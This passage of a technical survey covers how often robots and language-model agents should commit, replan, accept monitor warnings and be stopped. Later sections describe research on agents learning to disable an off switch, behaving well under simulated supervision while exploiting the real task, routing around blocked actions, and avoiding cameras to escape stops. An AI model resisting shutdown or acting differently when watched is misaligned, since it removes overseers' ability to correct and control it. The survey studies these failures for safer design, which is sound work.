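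This signal fails if the policy produces three nearly identical chunks, because they will then agree even on a mistake. It also fails if the world model is inaccurate or its predictions barely depend on the actions. The three predicted futures will probably all omit a person who unexpectedly moves the bottle, so they can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

Shin and colleagues train a network to estimate the expected return from executing the first action of a predicted chunk, the first two, the first three, and so on, before choosing again. The network computes all these values at once, and they differ only because of length, since all the candidates come from the same chunk. The system then picks a length at random, favouring those with higher values.

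This is the most direct signal because it measures the outcome the designer cares about, but it requires a reward and a lot of training. In the experiments, each system trained for a million steps on recorded data and another million by acting in simulation. The adaptive system beat one with a fixed chunk length in all six groups of benchmark tasks, for example by 67% to 57% at stacking and moving three cubes. But in most tasks it could choose chunks of up to 10 actions, twice the fixed system's usual length, and it learned values differently, so not all of the improvement comes from adapting the length. Choosing the length at random did worse, which is better evidence that the values helped.

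Commitments of similar length often have very close values, so small errors can change which length is chosen. The recorded data can also make long commitments look better than they are. If the demonstrators swerved whenever a person stepped out, the recorded sequences that contain a swerve end well, but a robot that commits to the same sequence in advance can't know whether anyone will step out.

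**Detected deviation.** The three methods above choose a horizon before the robot starts to move. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks during execution and interrupts the chunk if something goes wrong. A small network predicts how the image features should change after each action, and the system compares this prediction with the change the camera records. If the two changes point in different directions for several steps in a row, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and predicts again. The threshold for interrupting depends on recent mismatch scores, so a single odd image does not trigger an interruption.

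When the system predicts again, it also steers the new chunk towards correcting the error. In MetaWorld, a set of simulated arm tasks, discarding the chunk without this correction raised the success rate from 48.7% to 60.4%, about three-quarters of the total improvement. Adding the correction raised it to 64.4%.

This method can respond only to surprises that show up on camera. It may raise a false alarm when there is a shadow or the lens is blocked, and it may miss a grip that is slowly slipping where the camera can't see it. A problem that develops gradually can also raise the recent scores, which raises the alarm level. Because the comparison uses only the direction of change, it may miss an arm that moves the right way but much less than it should.

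Other methods decide how many actions to execute from the shape of the planned path or from how much the prediction varies while the model refines it, according to *Cognitive-Horizon Action Chunking* (2026).

### Adaptive horizons against a well-chosen fixed one

Adaptive methods often look impressive because they are compared with a poorly chosen fixed horizon. The next table shows how much of the improvement comes from adapting the horizon and how much comes from choosing a better fixed one, for three of the methods, all run with π0.5 in simulation.

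| Method and benchmark | A fixed horizon | A better fixed horizon | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHorizon, LIBERO | 70.6% (50 actions) | 95.0% (best for each task group) | 95.3% |
| CA3C, LIBERO-Plus | 88.1% (5 actions) | 92.9% (8 or 10 actions) | 93.5% |
| VLA-Corrector, RoboTwin | 65.4% (50 actions) | 69.4% (30 actions) | 73.1% |

A better fixed horizon would give nearly all of the improvement seen with AutoHorizon and CA3C, and the rest is too small to distinguish from chance. Without picking the most typical of the three chunks, CA3C's adaptive horizon reached 91.3%, slightly worse than always executing 8 actions. It used the maximum of 10 actions 68% of the time, so much of its benefit probably came from executing more than the original 5.

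AutoHorizon still saves the designer from running a sweep. On the real arm, it also scored higher than the best fixed horizon at putting the cube on the plate (92% against 81.5%), but with ten trials and very uneven results, the difference could easily be luck.

VLA-Corrector has the strongest evidence. In its RoboTwin test, which covered 5,000 episodes per method, it succeeded more often than a fixed horizon of 30, with 27% fewer model calls and almost exactly the same computing time per step. Pan and colleagues did not test shorter fixed horizons in RoboTwin. In MetaWorld, the shortest fixed horizons succeeded in about 64% of trials, using roughly four times as many calls as the longest. VLA-Corrector with a long horizon succeeded in 59% or 64%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Its main advantage may therefore be that it gets most of the benefit of looking often with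 a fraction of the model calls.

These benchmarks also barely test how a robot handles surprises, because the objects mostly stay where they are until the robot touches them. Pan and colleagues ran a more relevant test on a real arm, in which someone moved the object or the target during execution. Their method raised the success rate from 40% to 68%, with 60 trials per method, compared with an increase from 70% to 78% on ordinary pick-and-place tasks. They did not compare it with a shorter fixed horizon in that test either.

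A designer should probably start by tuning a fixed horizon, with asynchronous execution and smooth joins between action sequences, then add a check for deviations if objects can move unexpectedly. A method that predicts its own horizon is worth adding only if it outperforms that system.

### A slow level that responds to speech

In some robots, a slower model directs the one that produces action chunks. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Physical Intelligence. The manager, a vision-language model, receives the camera images and a request such as "make me a vegetarian sandwich", and produces a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The worker is π0, an earlier VLA from the same company, which turns the command into action chunks.

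The manager runs again after one second, or immediately when a person says something new. Shi and colleagues don't give the worker's control rate, but Black and colleagues report that π0 is designed for 50 actions per second. At that rate, the manager would run once every 50 actions, and the worker would produce a new chunk at least once in between.

Most of the skills in the training data last between one and three seconds, so the manager often has to repeat its command once or twice before the worker finishes. One second is therefore closer to a check interval than to a commitment horizon. But nothing in the design makes the manager keep its command. It receives the images and the request but not its previous command, so it repeats "pick up the lettuce" only if the new images lead it to the same answer. A switching margin or a record of the current command would make it stay with a command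 more reliably. Shi and colleagues also suggest detecting when the worker has completed a command before choosing the next.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, the robot responded well to speech. When a user said "that's not trash" while the robot was clearing a table, it put the bowl back down. A single VLA without a manager did not react to such remarks. When the researchers replaced the manager with GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, the new manager sometimes switched tasks too early or told the robot to pick up a new object while its gripper was full. A person typing the commands did better than either model. The worker made almost no mistakes when following that person's commands, so most of the remaining errors came from the choice of commands.

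Even when the manager runs immediately, the arm can't respond until the system has transcribed the speech and chosen a new command, and the worker has predicted a new chunk. Unless the controller discards the current chunk, the robot also finishes executing it, which takes up to half a second with 25 actions at 50 per second. That delay hardly matters for a correction about lettuce.

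## How often a language-model agent should revise its plan

A language-model agent makes a series of tool calls, such as searching files, running code or clicking on web pages, and reads each result before making the next call. Many agents first write a plan, then follow it for dozens of calls. The plan acts as the subgoal, and each call is one of the worker's steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, traces this split between planner and executor back to options and feudal learning.

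Revising a plan takes time and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It can also make the agent's work less coherent. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, combine these costs in one rule. An agent should write a new plan if

V(new plan) − V(old plan) > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

This is the switching margin again. The instability term grows when the agent plans more often and when its plans are poor.

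### Where the comparison breaks down

In many agents, the same model is both manager and worker. Paglieri and colleagues' agent writes either a plan followed by an action or an action alone, so one string of text contains the decision to plan, the plan and the action. If the model misreads the task, the plan and the actions will probably share the mistake, and there is no separate worker whose failures could expose it.

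Old plans also continue to influence a language-model agent after it replaces them. A robot's worker receives the new subgoal in place of the old one, but a language model rereads its history before each call, including everything it did under the old plan. Paglieri and colleagues limit this problem by deleting the previous plan when a new one appears and keeping only the last 16 observations, but the agent also loses whatever it learned before those observations.

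The cost of a decision, K in the earlier formula, isn't constant either. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that an agent has more to read before replanning as a task goes on, which makes later revisions slower and less predictable. If K is four times as large late in the task as it was early on, the agent should revise half as often under the square-root formula.

### How often to plan

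Paglieri and colleagues compared different intervals between plans in Crafter, a grid-based survival game that resembles Minecraft. They used two Llama models from Meta, both since superseded. The larger one had no special training, and the smaller one was trained to decide when to plan.

| Agent | When it plans | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
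| | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

For the larger model, planning every 4 steps raised the reward by about 10% over never planning, but used twenty times as many tokens. Planning at every step removed most of that gain. In a second task, where the agent searches a graph and can see only nearby nodes, the agent that planned at every step returned to the node it had just left more often than agents on other schedules. The robot that keeps turning round between two corridors has the same fault. Both tasks pause while the agent plans, so the results don't include any harm from delay.

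The best period also depends on the model. Before training, the 8B Llama did worse the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a superseded model, from Google, did worse on the graph task when it planned more, perhaps because the task was easy enough without a plan. Part of its loss in Crafter came from a formatting error, in which it confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its own reasoning. A designer who changes the model should test the period again.

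Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. Training worked, but it took two stages. A small model first imitated 1,024 games in which a large one planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then learned from reward. The trained model wrote a new plan after a median of 14 steps. Without the imitation stage, a model trained to plan scored lower (0.210) than one trained to act without plans (0.274).

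A penalty on each planning token made the trained agent plan less but hardly changed its score, so a well-trained agent may not need to write many plans. Written plans are still useful because a person can replace them. When a person wrote the plans, the agent collected diamonds, which it never did on its own.

Some tasks need almost no scheduled revision. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that reason before every call with agents that write a complete plan and revise it only when needed. On well-defined data retrieval and processing tasks, the two were equally accurate, and according to *The Horizon Gap*, the agents with complete plans used a third to a half as many tokens. Such tasks rarely change midway, so they are close to the best case for a long commitment.

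### Capping a session

A more drastic revision is to end the session, clear the agent's context and let a fresh agent continue from the saved files. *Humanize MLE Agents* tests this on 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. Two agents from different companies take turns in a shared workspace. Each session ends after at most k experiments, each of which trains and scores one candidate solution. The whole attempt lasts six hours, and the other agent spends the last 15 minutes reviewing the candidates and picking one.

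Agents seem to slow down in long sessions, which motivated the paper. Across six models, the average response was 30% to 45% shorter in hours 3 to 5 than in the first two hours. With alternation, the drop was 14%. Response length is a rough proxy for a model's effort, though, and a short response may be enough late in a task.

#### The theorem for caps

The original interruption theorem doesn't cover caps, which can end a session that was going well, so the paper adds up the gains and losses. For each session that the cap cuts short, let

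A = V(fresh session) − Q(continuing)

with both values calculated as if there were no further caps. The paper proves that the expected final quality with a cap, minus the expected quality without one, equals the expected sum of these A values. If a cap cuts three sessions, with A values of +3, +2 and −4 points, the net gain is 1 point. Capped alternation then beats the best single agent if this sum, added to the lead that uncapped alternation already has, is above zero.

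This result shows what a designer should measure, but not whether a cap will help. To estimate A, the designer would have to save the workspace at the cap, then continue from it once with the old session and once with a fresh one. The paper doesn't report such a test.

According to a second theorem, alternation will eventually exceed the limit of either agent alone. The theorem assumes that each pair of sessions has at least some fixed chance, a, of reaching a result beyond that limit, and this assumption is already most of the conclusion. The theorem also describes the long run. With a = 10% and k = 5, the bound requires 220 experiments for a 90% chance of success, but one of the actual runs with k = 5 had fewer than four sessions per competition before the final review, so at most about 20 experiments.

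#### What the logs show about k = 5

To choose k, the paper analyzed eleven configurations that had run without a cap. Six were single agents, and five were pairs that switched only when an agent ended its own session. For each session, the paper calculated how much of the total improvement had occurred after the first k experiments.

| First k experiments | Share of the improvement | Average share of a session's experiments |
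|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.15% | 24.76% |
| 3 | 93.35% | 54.88% |
| 5 | 97.83% | 73.77% |

Most of the improvement within a session came early, but nobody stopped the sessions at five to test whether a cap there would keep 97.83% of the final result. An agent that starts with an empty context may spend its first experiments rediscovering what the previous agent had learned, or it may find something better.

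The 73.77% is an average over sessions, and a session with five experiments or fewer counts as 100%, so the figure does not imply a saving of 26% in experiments. If one session has 4 experiments and another has 50, the average share is 55%, but the first five experiments of each make up only 17% of the total. The last 2% of improvement may also matter, since a small rise on a leaderboard can decide whether a solution wins a medal.

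#### Actual capped runs

The paper then reports results for different caps with GPT-5.6-sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. The table counts medals of any colour in the 75 competitions, with one run per row.

| Starts first | Cap | Medals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1 | 49 | 65.3% |
| GPT | 3 | 50 | 66.7% |
| GPT | 5 | 53 | 70.7% |
| GPT | None | 58 | 77.3% |
| Kimi | 5 | 50 | 66.7% |
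| Kimi | None | 42 | 56.0% |

Working alone, GPT averaged 68.0% and Kimi 54.2%. When the two worked together, the cap of five was associated with five fewer medals if GPT started and eight more if Kimi did, probably because of how the agents shared the time. Without a cap, the starting model used over 80% of the six hours, which helps if it is the stronger one. Averaged over both orders, the cap made little difference (68.7% with it, 66.7% without), but it made the result depend less on which model started.

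Even these differences may be partly luck. In the uncapped run that GPT started, Kimi had not responded in 56 of the 75 competitions when 15 minutes remained. GPT therefore worked mostly alone in that run, yet the run scored 77.3%, nine points above GPT's usual score.

A cap on experiments doesn't limit time either. When Kimi started with a cap of five, it still used 81% of the six hours. The cap also doesn't end every session. Across the paper's six main configurations, 46% of the sessions that finished before the deadline ended on their own before the fifth experiment.

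The best pair, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol with a cap of five, won medals in 78.2% of competitions, compared with 72.4% for Opus alone. That gain could come from using two different models, the empty context, the cap or the final review. None of the paper's ablations pairs a model with a fresh copy of itself, which would separate the effect of using two different models from the other three. Newer versions have since replaced both models, and the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in a later test.

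### When the request changes midway

A user's correction, unlike an agent's own decision to replan, gives the agent information it could not have found itself, but the agent may fail to use it.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this within a single answer in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They cut off a reasoning model's working, the text it writes before it answers, at points from 10% to 90% of its usual length. They then inserted an order to answer, a request to hurry or a correction to the problem. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which are all small and lag far behind the best of late 2026. Commercial services don't let outsiders insert text into a model's working, so the study provides little evidence about the leading models.

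- **An order to answer.** Accuracy was usually higher the later the order came. After an early order on hard problems, some answers were up to ten times longer than normal, because the model continued its working inside the answer, for example in code comments.
- **A request to hurry.** On hard problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%, mostly because models sometimes abandoned their working within a few words.
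- **A correction.** Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In most of the errors, the model questioned the correction and went on solving the original problem.

Late corrections probably do more harm because the model has more old working to reread. Wu and colleagues partly remedied this by adding a sentence in the model's own voice stating that it had verified the update. This removed the loss on two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on harder maths and coding. Continuing from the old working also usually took less computation than starting again. But the same sentence would make a false correction more persuasive, so a system should add it only after checking who sent the update.

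Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding a route. A simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail when the agent was 60% of the way through. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of tasks within 30 actions of the update, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38%. Three open-weight models completed 23% to 30%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the update. Anthropic has since replaced all three Claude models.

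In one example of the stale-context problem, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong route. A successful agent updated the form and recalculated the route before answering.

These success rates don't isolate the effect of interruption. In the comparison runs, the agent received only the first, incomplete request, so most of those runs were bound to fail. A fairer comparison would give the agent the full request at the start, which would show how many tasks it fails even without interruption.

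The comparison does give some evidence about harm, though. Across the six models, 20 of the 105 runs that succeeded without the added requirement failed once the user had sent it, while 271 of the 885 runs that failed without it then succeeded.

### Warnings that spoil good runs

Many systems add a monitor that predicts failure and tells the agent to reconsider. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, showed that an accurate monitor can still make an agent worse. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

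p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). If intervention rescues 20% of failures and spoils 20% of successes, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as the monitor, using 7,636 steps from earlier runs. It rated a step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or let the action stand and added a warning. They tried each method with and without a correction for overconfidence. The table shows success rates without the monitor and with the best of these four versions.

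| Agent | HotPotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The monitor helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, and the gains were small and came from picking the best of four versions. With the monitor, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. MiniMax and the makers of GLM have since released newer models, and the effect varies so much between agents that its size may be different for them.

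Better predictions would not have helped much. With Qwen on HotPotQA, the agent scored 57% with no intervention and 51% with the monitor. Interrupting at random at the monitor's usual rate gave about the same result, 49%. Even a perfect monitor, which steps in only on runs that would fail, would have added just 4 to 8 points. Choosing the better of two complete runs would add 7 to 11, but it requires a second run. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%, which was better than the monitor at its standard setting but still worse than no intervention.

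Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot on about 50 tasks to estimate p, r and d. On ALFWorld, their pilot gave p = 89%, r = 12% and d = 56%. The threshold is then 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. But few tasks succeeded, so the estimate of d is based on about five tasks per run.

The pilot should also include a second run without intervention. Picking the better of two runs would raise Qwen's score on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%, which implies that about 11 of every 57 successes would fail on an ordinary rerun. Without the second run, a designer would attribute those failures to the monitor.

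Intervention can work when it is more specific. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a system that holds back a coding agent's edits until the agent has examined the relevant evidence. For example, the agent may have to read the code that calls a function before changing that function. ECLoop checks the record of what the agent has opened and run, and lists any evidence that is missing.

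On 500 real software bugs, ECLoop raised the success rate by 4.8 to 11.8 points in four combinations of model and agent software, and used 1% to 12% fewer tokens. One combination, which used MiniMax-M2.5, rose from 75.8% to 80.6%. With a starting success rate that high, an intervention helps only if the share of failing runs it rescues is more than three times the share of successful runs it spoils. ECLoop probably meets this condition because it requests a particular missing fact and leaves the existing work in place, whereas a general warning gives the agent reason to reconsider everything it has done.

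### Choosing what triggers a revision

An agent can revise its plan on a schedule, when something surprises it, or when someone gives it new instructions.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compared replanning on a schedule with replanning on surprise, in a task where an agent works alongside a partner. The agent predicts what its partner will do and replans when the partner does something else. In one setting it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps took 43 revisions and earned 1,490, and asking a separate language model when to replan took 119 and earned 1,480. The rewards are too close to rank the methods, but replanning on surprise needed far fewer revisions.

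Surprise can prompt an agent to replan only if the agent has made a prediction that events can contradict. A coding agent that expects a test to pass will be surprised when it fails. But if the agent has misunderstood what the user wanted, every test may pass and nothing will surprise it. Lack of progress can also go unnoticed, since each failed search looks like an ordinary result. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes that in such cases the agent replan every H steps, and also whenever a subgoal takes longer than its allotted number of steps. For agents that write their own plans, the limit on each subgoal seems more useful than the fixed schedule, because it adds no replanning while work is on track.

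A scheduled review may repeat the original mistake if the same model does it with the same history. Starting a fresh session removes that history, including any useful knowledge in it, so it makes most sense at a natural boundary, after the agent has saved its results.

An agent should check its plan as soon as it receives new instructions, then decide how much of the plan to keep. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) compares the value of each option, with repair worth less the more of it the plan needs. If a new plan would be worth less than giving up, the agent should repair the old plan while that is worth more than giving up, and otherwise abandon it. In the map example, repair was enough because the agent could keep its page and destination, though it had to change the starting point and recalculate the route. A designer can enforce this kind of repair by making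 the agent list which earlier results depend on the old instruction and blocking its final answer until it has checked each one.

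## Stopping the worker from outside and recovering from errors

A manager that interrupts by comparing values stops the worker only when it estimates that a fresh choice is worth more than continuing. Suppose the delivery robot's map shows a glass door as open, but a person in the corridor can see that it is shut. The manager estimates that continuing is worth 0.9 and a fresh choice 0.8, so it carries on, and checking more often only repeats the mistake. People most need an outside stop when the manager's estimates are wrong like this, so the stop must not depend on those estimates or on when the manager next checks.

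Some systems now have interrupts that fall between the two. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot agent that writes its own stop conditions, which run alongside the robot's policy. In one episode, a condition fires when a person with a mop comes within 0.3 metres of the robot's base. The agent backs the robot away and resumes the task with a new condition. That condition fires at a spot the person has just left, so the agent rewrites it. The conditions can fire without waiting for the agent, which takes seconds to make each decision, but they cover only dangers the agent foresaw.

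### From the button to the next decision

A complete stop passes through both levels:

1. A button or monitor sends the signal straight to the worker's controller, and separately to the manager.
2. The controller halts the worker and discards any queued actions.
3. A fixed routine, which neither level can change, brings the system to a safe state.
4. The manager cancels the subgoal, its timer and any later subgoals that depend on it.
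5. Once a person clears the stop, the manager makes a fresh decision from the current state.

A worker sometimes has to move before it can stop safely. For example, a delivery robot that stops in a lift doorway traps the people inside, so its stopping routine might first move it out of the doorway.

If the signal reaches only the manager, the robot keeps moving until the next subgoal boundary. With a 300-step subgoal, it travels another 15 metres on average, over 150 steps, and 30 metres in the worst case. A signal sent straight to the motor controller stops it within about half a metre. The patrol agent of Li, Cao and colleagues missed so many alarms because it, too, could respond only at boundaries.

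If a stop signal reaches only the worker, the robot halts but the subgoal "east doorway" stays active. The worker therefore sets off again as soon as someone releases the button.

Software agents have more parts to stop. A coding agent may have one tool running, several more in the queue, an approval request on the screen and a helper agent working elsewhere. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software around a model, requires that after a stop no new tool starts, no new request goes to the model, open approval requests disappear and helpers stop. It lists as still open the requirements that the model later receives only true information about what happened and that the program exits properly. *Sema Code* (2026) handles an interrupt differently depending on when it arrives. For example, if the model has chosen its tool calls but none has started, the system records a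 cancellation for each one, because a call without a result would cause errors later.

A framework can also report a stop before it is complete. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined six agent frameworks and found tool effects that occurred after the caller had seen the cancellation, and others that completed after a reported timeout. An email could still go out after the operator sees "cancelled" on the screen. Anyone who tests a stop should therefore check the mailbox or the database rather than rely on the framework's status message.

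### How much review a long commitment needs

Suppose a task takes 600 steps, errors are equally likely at any step, and a human reviewer always catches an existing error. Reviewing every 10 steps takes 60 reviews and leaves about 5 steps, on average, between an error and its discovery. Reviewing every 60 steps takes 10 reviews but increases that average delay to about 30 steps.

An automatic monitor can recover much of the difference. If it catches 80% of errors within 2 steps and the reviews catch the rest, the average exposure with a period of 60 is about

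0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 steps

Missed errors account for 6 of those 7.6 steps, so halving the misses would lower the average more (to 4.8) than responding instantly to every caught error would (to 6.0). The next table varies the catch rate.

| Reviews | Errors the monitor catches | Average exposure | Errors still running after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | No monitor | 5.0 steps | 0% |
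| Every 60 steps | No monitor | 30.0 steps | 83% |
| Every 60 steps | 50% | 16.0 steps | 42% |
| Every 60 steps | 80% | 7.6 steps | 17% |
| Every 60 steps | 90% | 4.8 steps | 8% |
| Every 60 steps | 99% | 2.3 steps | 1% |

The monitor has to catch about 89% of errors to match the average for reviews every 10 steps. But if harm becomes permanent after 10 steps, reviewing every 10 steps prevents all permanent harm, while infrequent review with a monitor that catches 90% of errors still lets one error in twelve cause it.

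Reviewers also miss errors. If each review independently catches an error 80% of the time, exposure at a period of 60 steps rises from 30 steps to 45. With the 80% monitor, it rises from 7.6 steps to 10.6. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a mistake that looks normal in the log will probably get past both the monitor and the reviewer.

False alarms offset some of the reduction in stops. One false alarm per 100 steps adds 6 needless stops to the 10 reviews, for a total of 16, which is still far fewer than 60. At one per 12 steps, the system bothers people as often as it would with a review every 10 steps, and some of the needless stops will spoil work that was going well.

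### How people supervise agents in practice

The best recent data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed the use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users turned off step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work from the user's message until the agent stops.) With experience, people seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is closer to the monitor's role in the table than the reviewer's.

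These rates don't measure how well people monitor the agent, because nobody knows how many errors they missed. Many of the interruptions had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user added technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

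Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are useful, but an agent has no reason to ask when it is mistakenly confident that it is right.

The arrangement described in the February data has since changed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace manual approval by default on individual and team plans. In Anthropic's own testing, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. When it blocks a risky action, the agent keeps working and looks for another route. That isn't enough for a person who wants the agent to stop altogether. In *Agentao* (2026), a similar runtime for agents, the model receives an instruction after a denied or cancelled call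 not to attempt the same action by other means.

### Agents that don't learn to avoid the stop

An agent that learns from reward may learn to avoid being stopped if stops reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it receives nothing. If the robot counts these shutdowns as part of the task, its average reward for going outside is only 0.5, and it learns to stay indoors. A robot with more options might learn to disable its shutdown button.

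Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, so that it isn't part of the environment. The policy that the agent actually follows is

θ·I·π_stop + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_stop is the interruption policy (such as "back away from the cliff"), and I is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption and 0 if not. θ is the probability that the agent then obeys, which rises towards 1 over time. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any interruption rule and any π_stop, some schedule for θ lets it keep learning the original task, so that in the limit its own policy does as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

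Q-learning meets this definition because of the target it uses to update a value:

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

The target uses the value of the best next action, even if an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action that actually comes next, so a forced halt lowers the value of everything that led to it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interruptions, using a small example in which the discount factor γ is 0.5. One course of action earns 1 per step and is worth 2 without interruptions, but it passes through a state where an interruption forces an action that earns 0. If the agent obeys the interruption at least half the time, that course is worth at most 1.75. A second course earns 0.9 per step, is never interrupted and is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns to prefer the second course, while Q-learning learns to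 prefer the first. Safe Sarsa corrects this by drawing the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, even when the agent was forced to take a different action.

The guarantee has several limits:

- The agent must sometimes ignore the button while it learns, or it could never explore the states where people always stop it. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, θ is 1 − 1/log t, so a press would still fail 7% of the time after a million steps. That may be acceptable in a simulator but not near people. An agent that has finished learning can obey every time.
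- The result for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes.
- The agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so the warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain and someone has to keep fetching it.
- For stops that people announce in advance, such as one hour every night, the agent should prepare by finishing or securing its work. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

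They also left open whether methods that search directly for a high-scoring policy could be made safe. Langlois and Everitt (2021) largely answered that question in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showing that the outcome depends on the objective an algorithm satisfies in the limit. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without overrides, while a method that maximises the reward actually received takes overrides into account and avoids them when doing so increases that reward.

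In a grid with an off switch, ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, and so did an evolution strategy, which searches for high-scoring policies. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa left it alone, although some Safe Sarsa runs wavered late in training. In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it exploit a flaw in the real task. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task.

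A third test showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. The agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored the later loss of control. A delivery robot trained this way might ignore damage to its own wheels, so the designer has to record a stop as an override and a damaged wheel as part of the world.

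### What to do with stopped runs of a long option

The standard method updates an option's value when the option ends, but a stopped run has no proper ending. Long options make this learning problem worse because they are more likely to be stopped. If the chance of a stop is 0.2% per step, stops cut short 2% of options that would otherwise last 10 steps, 18% of those that would last 100 and 45% of those that would last 300.

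Suppose the option "east doorway" succeeds in 80% of runs and earns a reward of 1. In the other 20%, the robot heads into a crowd where it would get stuck, so a supervisor stops it and it earns nothing. The option is worth 0.8 on average. If the designer discards the stopped runs as incomplete, only the successes remain and the estimate rises to 1.0. A safer route that always earns 0.9 then looks worse, so the manager chooses the east doorway more often, and the supervisor has to stop the robot more often as a result.

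*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example with single actions. Before discounting, one action is worth 1/3 and the other 1/2. Deleting every interrupted episode raises the estimate for the first action to 2/3, so the agent switches to that action, which leads to interruptions.

Counting a stopped run as zero gives the right value here, because the robot would have failed in the crowd anyway. But if the supervisor also stops good runs, for example during a fire drill, the agent will undervalue a good option. The agent also has a reason to avoid being stopped by any means, such as taking corridors without cameras.

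One remedy is to learn normally from every step before the stop, then use the estimated value of continuing from there. Intra-option learning, described earlier, can do this. After a fire drill, continuing would have been worth 1, so the drill doesn't lower the option's value. In front of the crowd, continuing is worth 0, so the option's value is 0.8. But the agent can learn this value of 0 only if it sometimes continues into a crowd. If supervisors always stop it in time, it will never correct a mistaken estimate, so the designer would have to supply those runs from a simulator.

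Another approach is to compensate the agent for being stopped. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses ways to change rewards so that an agent has no motive to influence whether an event happens. In the simplest version, a robot that expected a reward of 0.7 for continuing receives 0.7 when someone stops it, so it has no reason to avoid or seek the stop. The weakness is that the amount depends on the agent's own estimate, which may be the error that made the stop necessary. A robot that overrates the crowded corridor would be rewarded as if it had got through.

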